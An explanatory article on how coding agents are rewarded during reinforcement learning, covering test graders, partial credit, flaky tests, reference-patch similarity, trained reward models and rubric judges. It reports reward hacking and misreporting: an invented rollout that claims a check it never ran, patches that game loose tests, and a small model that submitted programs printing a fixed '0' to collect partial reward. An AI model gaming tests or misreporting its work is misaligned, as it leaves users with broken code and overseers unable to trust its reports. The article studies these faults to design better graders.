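# Rewarding coding agents with several graders: tests, patches, tool use, behaviour and user experience

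## What is a coding agent graded on, and how does a grade change it?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository through tools. It searches and edits files, runs commands, and submits a patch (its proposed code changes) and a message to the user. Developers first train the underlying model on a great deal of text and code, then improve it as an agent with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model need not see a correct solution at this stage, since it learns only from the scores.

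A grader is any program, model or person that scores all or part of an attempt. Until recently the main grader was a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and check its output. Tests take little compute, and they check whether the code works, which is what users want most. But they don't score how readable the patch is, how many tool calls failed, whether the closing message is true, or how much the run cost. Developers now add graders for these as well.

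### One training step

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how the cloud company Nebius trained a 72-billion-parameter open model in this way. The loop starts from a task, which consists of a bug report or request like those users file on GitHub, a snapshot of the repository, and tests for judging whether a patch is correct. These usually include fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the snapshot and must pass once the patch is applied, and pass-to-pass tests, which already pass and must continue to do so. The team started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories and kept 7,249. It discarded the rest for reasons that included unclear descriptions and tests that gave inconsistent results over 50 runs.

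The training software loads the repository into a sandbox, a container where the agent can run commands without affecting anything outside. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and context, and runs its commands in the sandbox. The Nebius harness offers shell commands, an edit command that replaces a range of lines, a few search and navigation tools, and a submit command that ends the attempt. The model writes a command, the harness returns the output, and the model writes the next command with the whole history in view. This cycle can repeat for dozens of steps. A rollout is the complete attempt, including all the model's reasoning, tool calls, edits and messages.

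A single rollout has nothing to be compared with, so the software produces a group of them for the same task. The model picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts in a group differ, sometimes in one edit and sometimes in the whole approach. Golubev and colleagues used ten rollouts per task. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), another openly documented agent, used eight for each of 64 tasks, so every training step ran 512 containers at once. With several experiments running in parallel, the load at one point crashed the software that managed the containers.

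The graders then score each rollout, and the software combines their scores into one number, the reward. At Nebius the reward was 1 if the patch passed the tests and 0 if it did not, minus a penalty for rollouts that ran past a set number of steps. The software compares the rewards within each group, adjusts the model's weights slightly, and starts again with new tasks.

A reward is unreliable if the sandbox that produces it is faulty. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes how the team had long blamed its learning algorithm for slow progress and crashes. An audit then found that about 16% of early rollouts contained at least one sandbox failure. In some cases, a wrongly set environment variable had flipped the test verdict and so reversed the reward. After the team brought the error rate below 2%, training collapsed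 roughly a tenth as often.

### From reward to advantage

The usual way of turning rewards into an update is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does away with the critic and takes the average of the group as the expectation. In its simplest form:

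**advantage of a rollout = its reward − the mean reward of its group**

The advantage sets the direction and size of the update. For each token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model wrote in the rollout, the software calculates the change to the weights that would make that token more likely in that context. It then multiplies this change by the advantage, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The software skips text that the tools returned, since the model did not write it.

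If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Golubev and colleagues dropped such rollouts, and in the later stage of training they also removed tasks that the model solved too often or had never solved. Every token of a rollout also receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a clumsy command in the middle of a successful attempt as much as the edit that fixed the bug. KwaiKAT kept PPO and its critic partly because a critic lets the software penalise one bad tool call without penalising the whole rollout.

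Suppose an agent attempts one bug fix four times, and the task has five fail-to-pass tests. The rollouts are invented, but none of them is exotic:

- **Rollout A** passes all the tests with a small patch. It uses 40,000 tokens and its closing report is accurate.
- **Rollout B** passes too, with a sprawling patch and 70,000 tokens.
- **Rollout C** passes with a small patch but uses 100,000 tokens. It makes two malformed tool calls, and its report claims a check that it never ran.
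- **Rollout D** fails. It does find the right file, and its patch passes three of the five target tests.

If the tests are the only grader, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75, so the advantages are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. Training reinforces each token of A, B and C equally, including the false claim in C's report, and discourages everything in D, including the search that led to the right file. Nebius averaged its update over all the tokens in the batch, which gives long rollouts more total influence, so C could well count for more than A. Over many tasks, some of these effects may average out. If false claims are no more common among passing rollouts than among failing ones, a test-only reward neither encourages nor discourages them consistently.

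As first published, GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far they spread. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, because the spread there is small. They proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes this division as well as GRPO's division by response length, which penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also identifies the handling of the standard deviation as the difference that matters between the methods, since they all subtract the mean.

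This matters in practice when there are several graders. Suppose all four rollouts had passed and one had earned a style bonus of 0.01. Its plain advantage would be only 0.0075. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise that to about 1.73, the same size as the penalty D's failure would get by the same formula. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the makers of the code editor Cursor, says they left out the division when training their model because small differences in behaviour would otherwise receive enormous weight in a group where every rollout is equally correct.

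### Five kinds of grader

The reward has to include something besides the tests to distinguish A from B and C. Developers have added graders that fall roughly into four other kinds.

| Kind of grader | What it reads | What it returns | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test grader | The repository after the patch, by running fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests | Pass or fail, sometimes the share of tests passed | It passes a wrong patch because no test covers the fault |
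| Patch grader | The code changes, with the task and often the surrounding code | A score, or marks against a rubric (a written list of criteria) | It marks down a sound patch that takes an unexpected route |
| Tool-use grader | The log of tool calls and their error messages | A count or rate, usually turned into a penalty | It penalises repeated calls that the task really needed |
| Behaviour grader | The whole rollout, in order: searching, editing, testing | Rubric marks, or a list of faults found | It credits a test run that had nothing to do with the fix |
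| User-experience grader | Messages, progress updates, waiting time, tokens used | A score or a penalty | It prefers a short report that omits a needed warning |

In the example, a patch grader could separate A from B, and a tool-use grader would catch C's two malformed calls. A user-experience grader given only the closing report can't detect C's false claim, because the report reads well. Some grader has to compare the report with the log of what the agent ran. An ordinary test grader can detect D's partial progress if it returns the share of tests passed instead of just a fail.

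The division into five is for convenience, and developers divide grading differently. *Introducing SWE-1.5*, by Teo, Jha and colleagues at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, lists three mechanisms: classical tests, rubrics for code quality and approach, and an agent that tries out the finished feature in a browser. The browser agent serves the same purpose as the tests, but it works more like a model judge, a language model used as a grader. InfoQ (2025), reporting on a talk about OpenAI's service for training agents, classifies graders only by how they work: simple matchers, model judges, graders written as code, graders that run behind a web endpoint, and combinations of these. Any of these could be used for almost any row of the table.

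The rows overlap, too. Cursor penalises the agent for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, and counts this as a poor tool call. A user watching the list would more likely call it a misleading progress report. Token counts can measure wasteful tool use or approximate the user's bill. The division is useful because it separates graders by the evidence they need: the state of the repository, the patch, the call log, the full rollout, or what reaches the user.

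### From test results to mixed rewards

Training on execution results began with problems much smaller than a repository. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama models on competitive programming puzzles, with up to three tries at each. When a try failed the public tests, the model received the error output and could revise its program. The final reward included results from a separate set of private tests, so the model could not succeed by copying expected outputs from the feedback. The larger model's solve rate on the benchmark's test set rose from 27.5% to 40.1%. The trained models became much worse at repairing programs when given error messages from an unrelated problem, which is decent evidence that they had learned to use the feedback and had not merely become better at first guesses.

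Even that reward depended on more than tests. It was +1 if every test passed and −1 if any failed, with a 0.2 penalty for any response without valid code, because early experiments had produced invalid code in the intermediate tries. Developers of coding products also adjust rewards to discourage bad habits they notice. Cursor monitored its model during training, found it leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and describes adding behaviour rewards as such needs arose.

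In early 2025, *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to real software projects with a lightweight rule-based reward. Its model wrote each patch in a single pass, without the long exchange with a sandbox that later agents have. Together AI and the research group Agentica published DeepSWE that July. Its reward depended almost entirely on tests: 1 if the patch passed a selection of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, the model rose from 23% to 42% after 200 training steps. The Nebius agent rose from about 20% at the start of its reinforcement learning to 39% on the same benchmark. OpenAI has since stopped reporting results on this benchmark after finding signs that leading models could reproduce its solutions from memory, but a gain of that size by one model over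 one training run is hard to explain by memory alone.

The DeepSWE team also reported, from a few examples, that its agent had picked up good habits that no grader directly rewarded, such as thinking through edge cases and looking for existing tests to run. This somewhat weakens the case for more graders, since a test-only reward can favour careful work when passing the tests takes careful work. However, the team also found that an agent sometimes reached a correct patch by accident and then kept editing files at random, and the reward reinforced the random edits too. It therefore excluded from the update any rollout that ran out of time, steps or context, so that only attempts the agent had deliberately submitted would count.

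By autumn 2025, developers were saying openly that tests were not enough. Teo and colleagues wrote that a reward based only on verifiable correctness gives a model no incentive to write good code, and blamed it for verbose patches full of needless error handling. However, they had trained at a relatively small scale and expected stronger effects on code quality in later models, so their post is better evidence that developers saw a problem than that the proposed fix works. *SWE-RM* (2025) used a model to score the whole rollout without running any code, because good tests are scarce and often unreliable, and such a model can give finer grades than pass or fail. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave this kind of reward model rubrics written by people, arguing that a pass or fail at the end offers little guidance about the steps in between.

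By July 2026, KwaiKAT was combining several kinds of grader. The test result still carries the most weight, and a rollout earns that reward only if it passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. Rules deduct reward for faults such as malformed tool calls and repeated text, whether or not the tests pass. Failed rollouts can earn some reward for finding the right files and passing some of the tests, and a model trained as a judge assesses how the agent diagnosed the fault, checked its fix and chose its strategy. Under a reward like this, D would gain a little and C would lose a little. B's sprawling patch might well go unpenalised, because neither the reward rules nor the three headings of the judge's rubric mention patch size, although the team does score patches for smallness when it filters training data.

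## What do unit tests reward, and where do they mislead?

A test grader runs after the agent submits its patch. The grading software usually restores the task's official test files first, so any edits the agent made to them have no effect. It then runs a fixed list of tests, reads each result from the test framework's output, and compares the results with those a correct patch should produce. The agent doesn't see the fail-to-pass tests, so it works from the issue (the bug report or request) and any checks it writes itself.

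In most public training sets, the tests come from the pull request that originally fixed the bug, and the developer's fix serves as the reference patch. Before admitting a task, dataset builders run the tests on the broken repository, then again with the reference patch applied. They keep the task if the tests for the bug fail before the patch and pass after it, and the other tests pass both times. This shows that the tests can distinguish those two versions of the repository. It doesn't show how the tests perform on the thousands of patches an agent submits during training that match neither version.

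Most developers give the main reward only if every test on both lists passes. KwaiKAT argues that this keeps an agent from earning the reward with invalid code, by bypassing the intended logic or by weakening the tests. It also fits ordinary practice, since programmers wouldn't knowingly merge a bug fix that breaks the login page. The rule varies with the dataset. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the data company Snowflake trained agents on tasks from three public datasets. In R2E-Gym, the results must match a recorded list exactly, while in SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, tests outside the two lists don't affect the reward. The team also withheld credit from rollouts with malformed tool calls, regardless of their test results.

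### Credit for part of the work

All-or-nothing grading discards information about failures. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points to the weak learning signal when every rollout in a group fails, and the size of this problem is easy to calculate. If each rollout passes a task with probability q, a group of G rollouts has identical rewards with probability:

**q^G + (1 − q)^G**

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that, with groups of eight rollouts, 43% of groups give the model nothing to learn from when it passes one time in ten, and 66% when it passes one time in twenty. In practice, the waste can be large even on tasks of mixed difficulty. Early in one of their runs, Liu and colleagues found that 35% of rollouts were in groups that had failed entirely and another 17% were in groups that had passed entirely.

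Many failed runs come close to success. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI examined their model's failures on the DeepSWE benchmark (unrelated to Together AI's agent of that name) before training the model. The median failed run passed 86% of its target tests.

Of KwaiKAT's two incentives for failed rollouts, the one for file search uses precision, the share of retrieved files that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant files that the agent retrieved. The team's table of reward rules confirms that it combines them as an F2 score, which gives recall more weight:

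**F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)**

Suppose two files matter and the agent opens eight, including both. Precision is 0.25, recall is 1, and the F2 score is 1.25 ÷ 2 = 0.625. If four files matter and the agent opens only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.25, and the F2 score is 1.25 ÷ 4.25, or about 0.29. The more common F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, would give 0.4 in both cases. F2 makes sense for searching a repository because an extra file uses some tokens, while a missed file can make the fix impossible. A very broad search still loses credit, since opening twenty files to find the two that matter scores about 0.36.

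KwaiKAT describes the incentive for passing tests in two ways that don't quite agree. In the main text, a failed rollout earns credit for passing any subset of the two kinds of test. In the table of rules, it earns credit for measurable progress that introduces no regressions. To see why the difference matters, suppose the example task has 45 pass-to-pass tests as well as its five target tests. An agent that changes nothing already passes 45 of the 50, so a reward equal to the share of all tests passed would be 0.9.

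Mehta and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the target tests and using the pass-to-pass tests as a gate, which means the score counts only if all of the pass-to-pass tests pass. A rollout that passes the gate and 3 of 12 target tests earns 0.25. A rollout that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 pass-to-pass tests earns nothing, so the agent can't earn reward for new behaviour that breaks old behaviour.

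Under this rule, rollout D from the example would earn 0.6 for passing three of five tests, provided it broke nothing. The plain advantages become 0.1 for A, B and C and −0.3 for D, so training discourages D much less than before. If the software also divides by the standard deviation, as Mehta and colleagues do, the advantages are about 0.58 and −1.73 whether D earns 0 or 0.6, because the group has only two reward levels. Partial credit is therefore mainly useful in groups where no rollout passes, where it can rank the failures.

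The Surge AI model improved on all six benchmarks the team tried, including SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, where its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. But this was a single training run on newly written expert tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from partial credit.

Partial credit can also give an easy, incomplete solution a higher reward than a real attempt. Suppose a superficial patch reliably passes three easy tests out of five, while a proper redesign passes all five half the time and breaks something the other half. With all-or-nothing grading, the superficial patch scores 0 and the redesign averages 0.5. With gated partial credit, the superficial patch scores 0.6 and the redesign still averages 0.5, so training favours a patch that never fixes the bug. The share of tests passed also depends on how many tests someone happened to write for each requirement.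 Surge AI's experts wrote specifications whose requirements each map to one or more checks. This helps, but a trivial check still counts as much as a difficult one.

*Agnostics* (2025) reports a case of this from training a small model to write Lua programs. A program that ran without an error but produced wrong output received a reward of 0.2. The model learned to collect this reward, often by announcing a "draft" and submitting a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Models trained this way scored below the comparison model on both test sets. Running without an error is much easier than passing a hidden test, so this result is stronger evidence against careless partial credit than against KwaiKAT's version, which gives the most weight to the full test result.

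### Tests that accept wrong patches

With group-based training, a wrong verdict on one rollout changes the advantage of every rollout in the group. These are the plain advantages in the example, with all-or-nothing grading:

| Verdicts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| D passes by mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fails by mistake | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

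D's false pass removes the group's entire training signal. A false pass does more damage on a hard task. If all four patches are wrong and one passes by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25, so training reinforces a wrong solution, and the group contains no correct one to offset it.

Liu and colleagues checked how often public training tasks give full reward to a wrong patch. Of 21,099 tasks from three sources, 17,861 passed the standard check, which runs the tests with and without the reference patch. For each of these, an agent running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible but wrong patches that a programmer might write from the issue alone, such as a fix that handles the reported case but not the general one. The agent then scored the patches with the program that computes the training reward. On 5,351 of these tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned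 full reward.

Some tests accept patches that are obviously wrong. One issue asks for a class to be renamed from EnumMeta to EnumType, but a single line that makes the new name an alias of the old one passes all 20 tests without renaming the class. Another issue, from the image library Pillow, reports that a function for inverting images crashes on black-and-white ones. The only test that determines the reward calls the function and discards the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns the full reward. People who write tests for a pull request already have the fix and mostly want to stop the bug from coming back, so they have little reason to think up wrong fixes and rule them out.

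The 30% is the share of tasks on which some wrong patch can pass. The share of rollouts that get a false reward could be far lower. Liu and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because the agent may have missed shortcuts that exist. That holds only if the agent was right about which patches were wrong, which was a model's judgement. The team didn't independently check the agent's records, and relied instead on training experiments to test whether the label reflects a real property of the tasks.

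In these experiments, Snowflake trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. One experiment compared 7,500 tasks that survived the full audit with 7,500 others, matched by source. Snowflake reports that the model trained on the surviving tasks scored higher at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 points. However, the audit had rejected almost all of the comparison tasks. A developer who filters an ordinary mixture would probably see a smaller gain, since about 35% of the tasks Snowflake audited passed without any change.

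In the other experiment, which bears more directly on the tests, Liu and colleagues had an agent strengthen the loose test suites. Every new check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour, and the reference patch still had to pass. One wrong patch, for a tool that runs commands on code examples in documentation, had earned full reward by hard-coding two file extensions. It failed when the agent added a test with a custom extension. The team then trained on 4,889 tasks twice, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model reached 59.1% after 200 steps with the stronger tests, but never got above 55.5% in 350 steps with the originals.

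The model also appeared to learn less from the stronger tests. By step 250, it had solved 29.0% of the tasks on all eight attempts, compared with 40.9% with the original tests. Snowflake's summary attributes the difference to tasks the model had never really mastered. Liu and colleagues are more careful in the paper, noting that the two models were trained with different rewards, so the gap doesn't come from grading the same patches twice. Most of their comparisons also rest on one run each, and in related experiments they treat differences below about 2 points as ordinary variation between runs. The lead at every checkpoint is decent evidence that looser tests make worse training data, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

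### Tests that reject right patches

The same audit found correct patches that the tests reject on 3,143 tasks, or 17.6%. In one task, a program's help text omitted an option. The auditing agent added the option to the printed text and confirmed that it appeared, but scored zero because the test also requires the function to return the text. In the table above, a mistaken failure like this changes A's advantage from 0.25 to −0.5, so training discourages the best of the four rollouts and encourages the other two that passed twice as strongly.

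Sometimes the issue leaves out behaviour that the tests require. One issue for the project-template tool Cookiecutter requests that it not delete existing files when a custom script fails. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests require the same protection when a template fails to render, which the issue never mentions. An agent that did exactly what the user asked would pass one test and receive no reward. The team rewrote 1,233 issues to state such requirements, but only where they concerned behaviour that a user would notice. They dropped tasks whose tests required the reference patch's internal design, because describing that design in the issue would have the agent copy a solution instead of working out how to fix the bug.

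Benchmarks built by experts have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found material flaws in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had tests that enforced a particular implementation. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so many valid solutions fail with an import error.
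- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the issue didn't request. One problem came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, and its description covers one of them.
- 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only a selection of hard problems, and the 59.4% applies to those. It corresponds to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. Because the audit started from problems that a model kept failing, it was likely to find mostly tests that are too strict and had little chance of finding tests that accept incorrect solutions.

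Strict tests of this kind also favour memory over skill. OpenAI gives the example of a task in the web framework Django whose tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter existed, but a model that understood the bug without remembering the parameter would have had to guess.

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that advice, after a similar audit led the company to estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. This time the faults included tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the company's agent-based pipeline, so automated audits may well miss many loose tests.

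*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi looks for both kinds of error in an agent's real attempts. A coding agent tries each task four times, and an auditing agent receives all four rollouts with the issue, the tests and the reference patch. The auditor writes down what a correct solution requires, judges each patch against that, and compares its judgement with the reward. A passing patch that it considers wrong suggests that the tests are too loose, and a failing patch that it considers right suggests that they are too strict or that the run had a fault. Either disagreement marks the task for further review. This method focuses on errors that a model really makes, whereas the patches that Snowflake's agent invents can expose a shortcut before any model has found it. The four attempts are made before training, so they may not resemble what the agent tries after several hundred updates.

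### Flaky tests and faulty sandboxes

A flaky test gives different results on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or a network connection. This adds noise to the reward, and when every test must pass, one flaky test in a large suite can fail a good patch. The usual remedy is to run the tests repeatedly before training and reject tasks with unstable results. Xiaomi requires stable results over eight reruns, with and without the reference patch where there is one.

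Eight reruns will usually catch the flakiest tests. A test that fails at random one time in five has about a 17% chance of passing all eight runs, while one that fails one time in twenty has a 66% chance. The 50 runs that Nebius used would reduce that 66% to about 8%, but would take more than six times as much compute.

A sound test can still give a wrong result if the sandbox is faulty. KwaiKAT's audit found sandbox failures in about 16% of early rollouts and identified two large sources. The machines' disks were about 95% full at peak times, and the constant clean-up caused timeouts that invalidated 6% to 7% of rollouts. Removing unneeded container images earlier brought this below 1%. Wrongly set environment variables corrupted the results of another 6% to 7% of samples, which also fell below 1% after a fix. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with blank output for about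 the next 40 steps. Training collapses became rarer as the overall error rate fell, but the team fixed many things in the same period and can't attribute the improvement to any one of them.

Flipped verdicts are more harmful than timeouts because nothing marks them as errors. If 6% of verdicts are wrong and the errors are independent, 39% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one wrong verdict. Mehta and colleagues discard any group in which the infrastructure aborted a rollout and sample another task instead, which deals with crashes but doesn't catch flipped verdicts. KwaiKAT tries to prevent some flipped verdicts when it builds the sandbox. Because a command can report success although no test ran, the team reads the test framework's output and accepts a sandbox only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear in it and give the same results when rerun.

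### Running more than unit tests

Unit tests usually call particular functions, so a function's name can determine whether the code passes. Other executable checks examine the result more directly. In 700 of Surge AI's tasks, the agent works at a command line, and hidden programs then inspect the state of the system. Xiaomi trains agents to reproduce known security bugs by writing an input that crashes a program. Because a complex program can crash in dozens of unrelated ways, the grader accepts the input only if the type and location of the crash match the original bug report. The team preferred this simple comparison to a model judge, which could grade the same input differently from run to run.

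Developers can also generate new tests for each attempt. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) used two graders to choose the best of 26 attempts at each problem from SWE-bench Verified. One ran newly written tests that reproduce the bug, and the other read the whole rollout without running anything. The first picked a correct patch for 43.7% of problems, the second for 42.8%, and the two combined for 51.0%, so each must have caught errors that the other missed. Jain used them to select finished patches, and a grader that works for selection may be less reliable as a reward for training an agent.

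For features with a user interface, Teo and colleagues at Cognition use a browser agent to check that the finished product works from end to end. The check doesn't depend on function names, and it can find a button that does nothing even when every function behind it passes its tests. But the agent can misread a page or skip a step, and Teo and colleagues don't report its error rate. Many of their tasks combine the browser agent with conventional tests and rubrics.

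## How can a patch be graded beyond passing its tests?

Rollouts A and B from the example both pass every test, but A's patch is small and B's is sprawling. To reward them differently, a developer needs a grader that evaluates the code itself. Such a grader also helps on tasks without good tests. Researchers have tried comparing the patch with the programmer's own fix, training a model to predict whether a rollout succeeded, and grading the patch against a rubric written for the task.

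### Similarity to a reference patch

In SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues gave a model the issue and the full contents of the relevant files, and the model wrote its edits in a fixed search-and-replace format. The reward had two cases:

- **wrong format:** −1
- **correct format:** the similarity between the model's patch and the reference patch, from 0 to 1

A function from Python's standard library calculates the similarity. It finds stretches of text that appear in both patches in the same order, and returns:

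**similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both patches**

This measures how alike two patches look, which can differ a lot from how alike they behave. Suppose a function that averages a list crashes when the list is empty, and the issue asks for it to return 0. The programmer's fix adds a line that checks for an empty list. Another valid fix changes the existing calculation so that it never divides by less than 1. These are the scores if we compare only the lines that each patch adds:

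| Added line | Fixes the bug? | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| `if not xs: return 0` (the reference) | Yes | 1.00 |
| `return sum(xs) / max(len(xs), 1)` | Yes | 0.27 |
| `if not xs: return 1` | No | 0.95 |

A full patch also contains file names and unchanged lines, which would raise the lower scores but probably not change the order. If a group contained only the last two patches, the working fix would get an advantage of −0.34 and the broken one +0.34. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

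Even so, the model learned from the reward. Given the right files and one attempt per problem, it fixed 34.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while a version trained to imitate worked solutions fixed 29.6%. The untrained model fixed 5.4%, but comparing against it is misleading because only 12.2% of its answers were in the correct format, compared with 96% for the version trained by imitation.

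The team also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. The model trained with this reward reached 29.0%, and its average reward was still about zero at the end of training because patches almost never match the reference exactly. Partial similarity therefore carries some information, probably because a patch that edits the right lines in roughly the right way shares text with the reference.

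The method needs no sandbox, so Wei and colleagues could draw their tasks from about 11 million pull requests. But it's likely to become less useful as agents improve, since a capable agent finds more solutions of its own. The method would favour A over B if the programmer's fix was also small, and B over A if the programmer had rewritten the same code as B.

### A model trained to predict success

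A trained reward model can score a rollout without a reference patch. *SWE-RM* describes one that researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built from a 30-billion-parameter language model. They collected over 400,000 rollouts from Qwen and Claude models and kept about 100,000. They labelled each as resolved or unresolved by running the fail-to-pass tests.

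The reward model reads the whole rollout and the final patch, then answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the request. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

**score = P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO))**

Reading a whole rollout takes a large context window. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model could score only 12.5% of rollouts, compared with 99.5% at 128,000 tokens.

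Researchers had usually judged reward models by how well they choose the best of several attempts. SWE-RM found that this is a poor guide to how well a model works as a training reward. Two early versions of its model improved the agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to choose among attempts, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other.

Only the highest score matters when choosing a rollout, but every score affects the update in training. Suppose a reward model gives two correct rollouts 0.95 and 0.10, and two wrong ones 0.90 and 0.20. Choosing the highest score would select a correct rollout. But if training subtracts the mean of about 0.54 from each score, one wrong rollout would get an advantage of 0.36 and one correct rollout would get −0.44.

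The team therefore measured two further properties:

- **AUC** is the probability that a randomly chosen resolved rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen unresolved one. A score of 0.5 is chance. The version that trained well had an AUC of 0.764, and the other had 0.669.
- **Calibration error** is the average gap between the scores and the actual success rate. If rollouts that score about 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the gap there is 0.3. The two versions had errors of 0.077 and 0.210.

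This experiment can't show which property matters more, because the version that failed was worse on both and was trained on different data. *SWE-RM* gives a mathematical argument for calibration, but it treats the score as the whole reward and doesn't compare rollouts within a group. Group comparison subtracts the mean score, so overrating every rollout by the same amount does no harm. Errors that vary between rollouts of the same task are still harmful, because subtracting the mean doesn't remove them.

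To train an agent, the team added the score to the test result:

- **passes the tests:** 1 + score
- **finishes but fails:** score
- **doesn't finish:** score − 0.5

A passing rollout therefore never earns less than a failing one, and the score mostly separates rollouts with the same test result. If SWE-RM gave the four example rollouts 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, their rewards would be 1.9, 1.8, 1.8 and 0.3. The advantages would be 0.45 for A, 0.35 for B and C, and −1.15 for D. The team's training method also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in score when every rollout passes.

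The main experiment trained the same 30-billion-parameter agent with different rewards. The agent reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified with the tests alone and 54.8% with the combined reward. With SWE-RM's score alone, it improved faster at first but had a weaker final result. Training with a poorly calibrated reward model gave much worse results on the four other benchmarks. On Terminal Bench, for instance, the agent scored 15.0%, compared with 30.0% when trained with the tests alone.

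Three points on this benchmark is 15 problems, and the agent made one attempt at each. That is only slightly more than the 2 points Snowflake treated as ordinary variation in its own training runs. But the combined reward also beat the tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four other benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The baseline is a more serious concern because its reward used only the fail-to-pass tests, so it didn't penalise an agent for breaking existing behaviour. Some of the gain may have come from SWE-RM detecting damage that ordinary pass-to-pass tests would also have caught.

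SWE-RM learns to predict whether a patch passes the tests, because its training labels depend only on them, so it also doesn't really grade patch quality. It would score B below A only if sprawling patches failed more often in its training data.

### A rubric written for the repository

A grader can score a patch against a rubric that spells out what a good patch should do. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-phase method from the data company Scale AI.

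In the first phase, an agent explores the repository as it was before the fix. It can search, read files and run commands, but it can't see the reference patch, the hidden tests or the project's later history. It then writes a list of criteria under four headings:

- **File change:** the edits are small, local and sufficient.
- **Spec alignment:** the patch does what the issue asks.
- **Integrity:** the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things widely or change dependencies without need.
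- **Runtime:** the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). In the second phase, a judge model receives the issue, the criteria and a finished patch. It marks each criterion as met or not met without running any code. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets:

**score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria**

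The judge's input excludes the rollout, so the agent's explanations can't affect the grade. Each task needs only one rubric, which costs about 25 cents to write. Grading a patch costs about a third of a cent.

Exploring the repository makes the criteria more specific. For one task, a model that had read only the issue wrote that the patch should modify the file with the "HTML generation logic". After exploring, it named the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`. A long list of specific criteria also gives finer scores. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, points out that a rubric with 22 criteria can separate a patch that meets 18 of them from one that meets 15, whereas with five criteria the two might score the same.

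To test the method, the team had two models each generate 16 patches for every problem in SWE-bench Verified, then used different graders to choose one. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the official tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
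| A judge that reads only the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The official tests (the best possible choice) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

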